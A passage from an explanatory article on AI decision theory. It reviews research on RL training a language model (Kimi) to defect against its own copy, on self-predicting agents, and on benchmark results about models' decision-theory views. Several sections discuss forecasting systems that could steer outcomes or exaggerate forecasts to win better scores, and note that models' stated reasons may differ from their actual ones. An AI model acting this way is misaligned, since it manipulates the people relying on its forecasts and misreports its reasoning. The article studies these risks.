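The table assumes that forecasts affect outcomes during training and that twins explore independently. The first row matches none of CDT, EDT and UDT, the second matches CDT, and the third matches both EDT and UDT. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning runs give a reason not to rely on the second row, since a learner that keeps exploring and remembers little can mistake a correlation with its own past behaviour for a benefit of the action.

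Researchers interested in performance tend to see the second row as a defect. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. A forecasting program built on that advice would do better in Newcomb's problem but would also be more likely to exaggerate a sealed forecast.

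### Agents that predict themselves

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025 come to reason evidentially in a different way. They don't need to be rewarded for cooperating with their copies, because their model of the world includes their own actions and so already contains the correlation between those actions and what their copies do.

Such correlations could be common. Meulemans and colleagues say they could arise because several AI systems come from the same base model, or because systems built separately arrive at similar solutions to the same task. They see a resemblance between their agents and current language models, which learn to predict text that includes both observations and actions. But developers usually start with that predictive model, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever worked in the past. Meulemans and colleagues want agents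 to plan with the predictive model instead.

For a forecasting system, that change could matter more than the scoring rule. A network might forecast honestly while it only outputs probabilities, but steer the outcome once someone adds a planner that uses the same network to find which forecast goes with the best score. The 2025 results are theorems about idealised agents, so they don't establish that a trained language model would plan this way.

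### Training a language model to defect

A 2026 experiment tested how reinforcement learning affects a language model's views on decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

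For each version, the researchers drew 16 answers from the model at every step. They graded each answer by its average result against the other 15, then reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperator averages 0.47 points and each defector 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely, until every answer defects and earns nothing.

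Reinforcement learning can push a model towards either theory, depending on whether the grades compare whole models or individual answers. If the model cooperates with probability c, two independent answers earn an average of c points each, so a method that compared whole models would push c up to 1. A method that grades each answer against other answers from the same model takes those others as given, as a causal reasoner does.

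After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, even though the training involved only specific dilemmas. The researchers also asked it 130 questions about its attitudes. Its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports on 24 of them, and changed the other way on 2. The researchers simplified the set-up to make the effect easier to observe. They expect the pressure toward CDT to be weaker and noisier in more general training with several agents, and think other training might easily cancel it.

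The training rewarded defection, which for the twin forecasters would mean sealing their honest forecast of 90%. Cooperation between copies is good for depositors only if the copies' shared interest matches the depositors' interest.

### What models say and what they forecast

The attitude questions come from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of those right. These 407 test whether a model can work out what follows in a situation that involves copies or predictions of itself. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. A model with that skill could probably work out that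 an evidential reasoner would exaggerate a sealed forecast, but it might not exaggerate one itself.

Models' stated preferences have mostly moved away from CDT. Oesterheld and his co-authors found in 2024 that models that were better at decision theory, or more capable in general, were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that models from early 2026 took one box and also chose to smoke in the example where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. That combination fits functional decision theory better than a simple version of either CDT or EDT. In the Kimi experiment's comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct in all 100 trials.

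Nobody has established why models hold this view. They may have picked it up from online discussions where it is popular, or learned it from other models' answers. If training with several agents usually affected models the way it affected Kimi, one would expect them to drift towards CDT, so either such training is uncommon or something else outweighs its effect.

These answers are weak evidence about behaviour. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* cautions that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. Its author's pilot tests also suggested that models cooperate with a twin less readily than they take one box, although the two problems have the same structure. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. After training, Kimi agreed in 18 of 20 trials that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none before. But it never said yes,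 before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma.

Some questions also measure more than one thing. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an Anthropic model, discusses a question about a programmer whose code will train an agent to behave more like a causal reasoner than an evidential one. The model was asked four times whether an assistant must warn her, and its answer was no each time. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but it could equally reflect a view about when assistants should speak up.

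None of these tests has a model make a forecast whose score depends on how readers respond. Researchers could use the bank example to test this by giving a model the response function and the quadratic rule, then asking for a forecast in both the public case and the twin case. The twin case would separate causal from evidential reasoners. The public case would identify a model that had only learned to match outcomes, because such a model would report a fixed point instead of 100%. A model that says it would take one box in Newcomb's problem might behave in any of these ways, since its views on that problem and its forecasting habits may come from different parts of its training.
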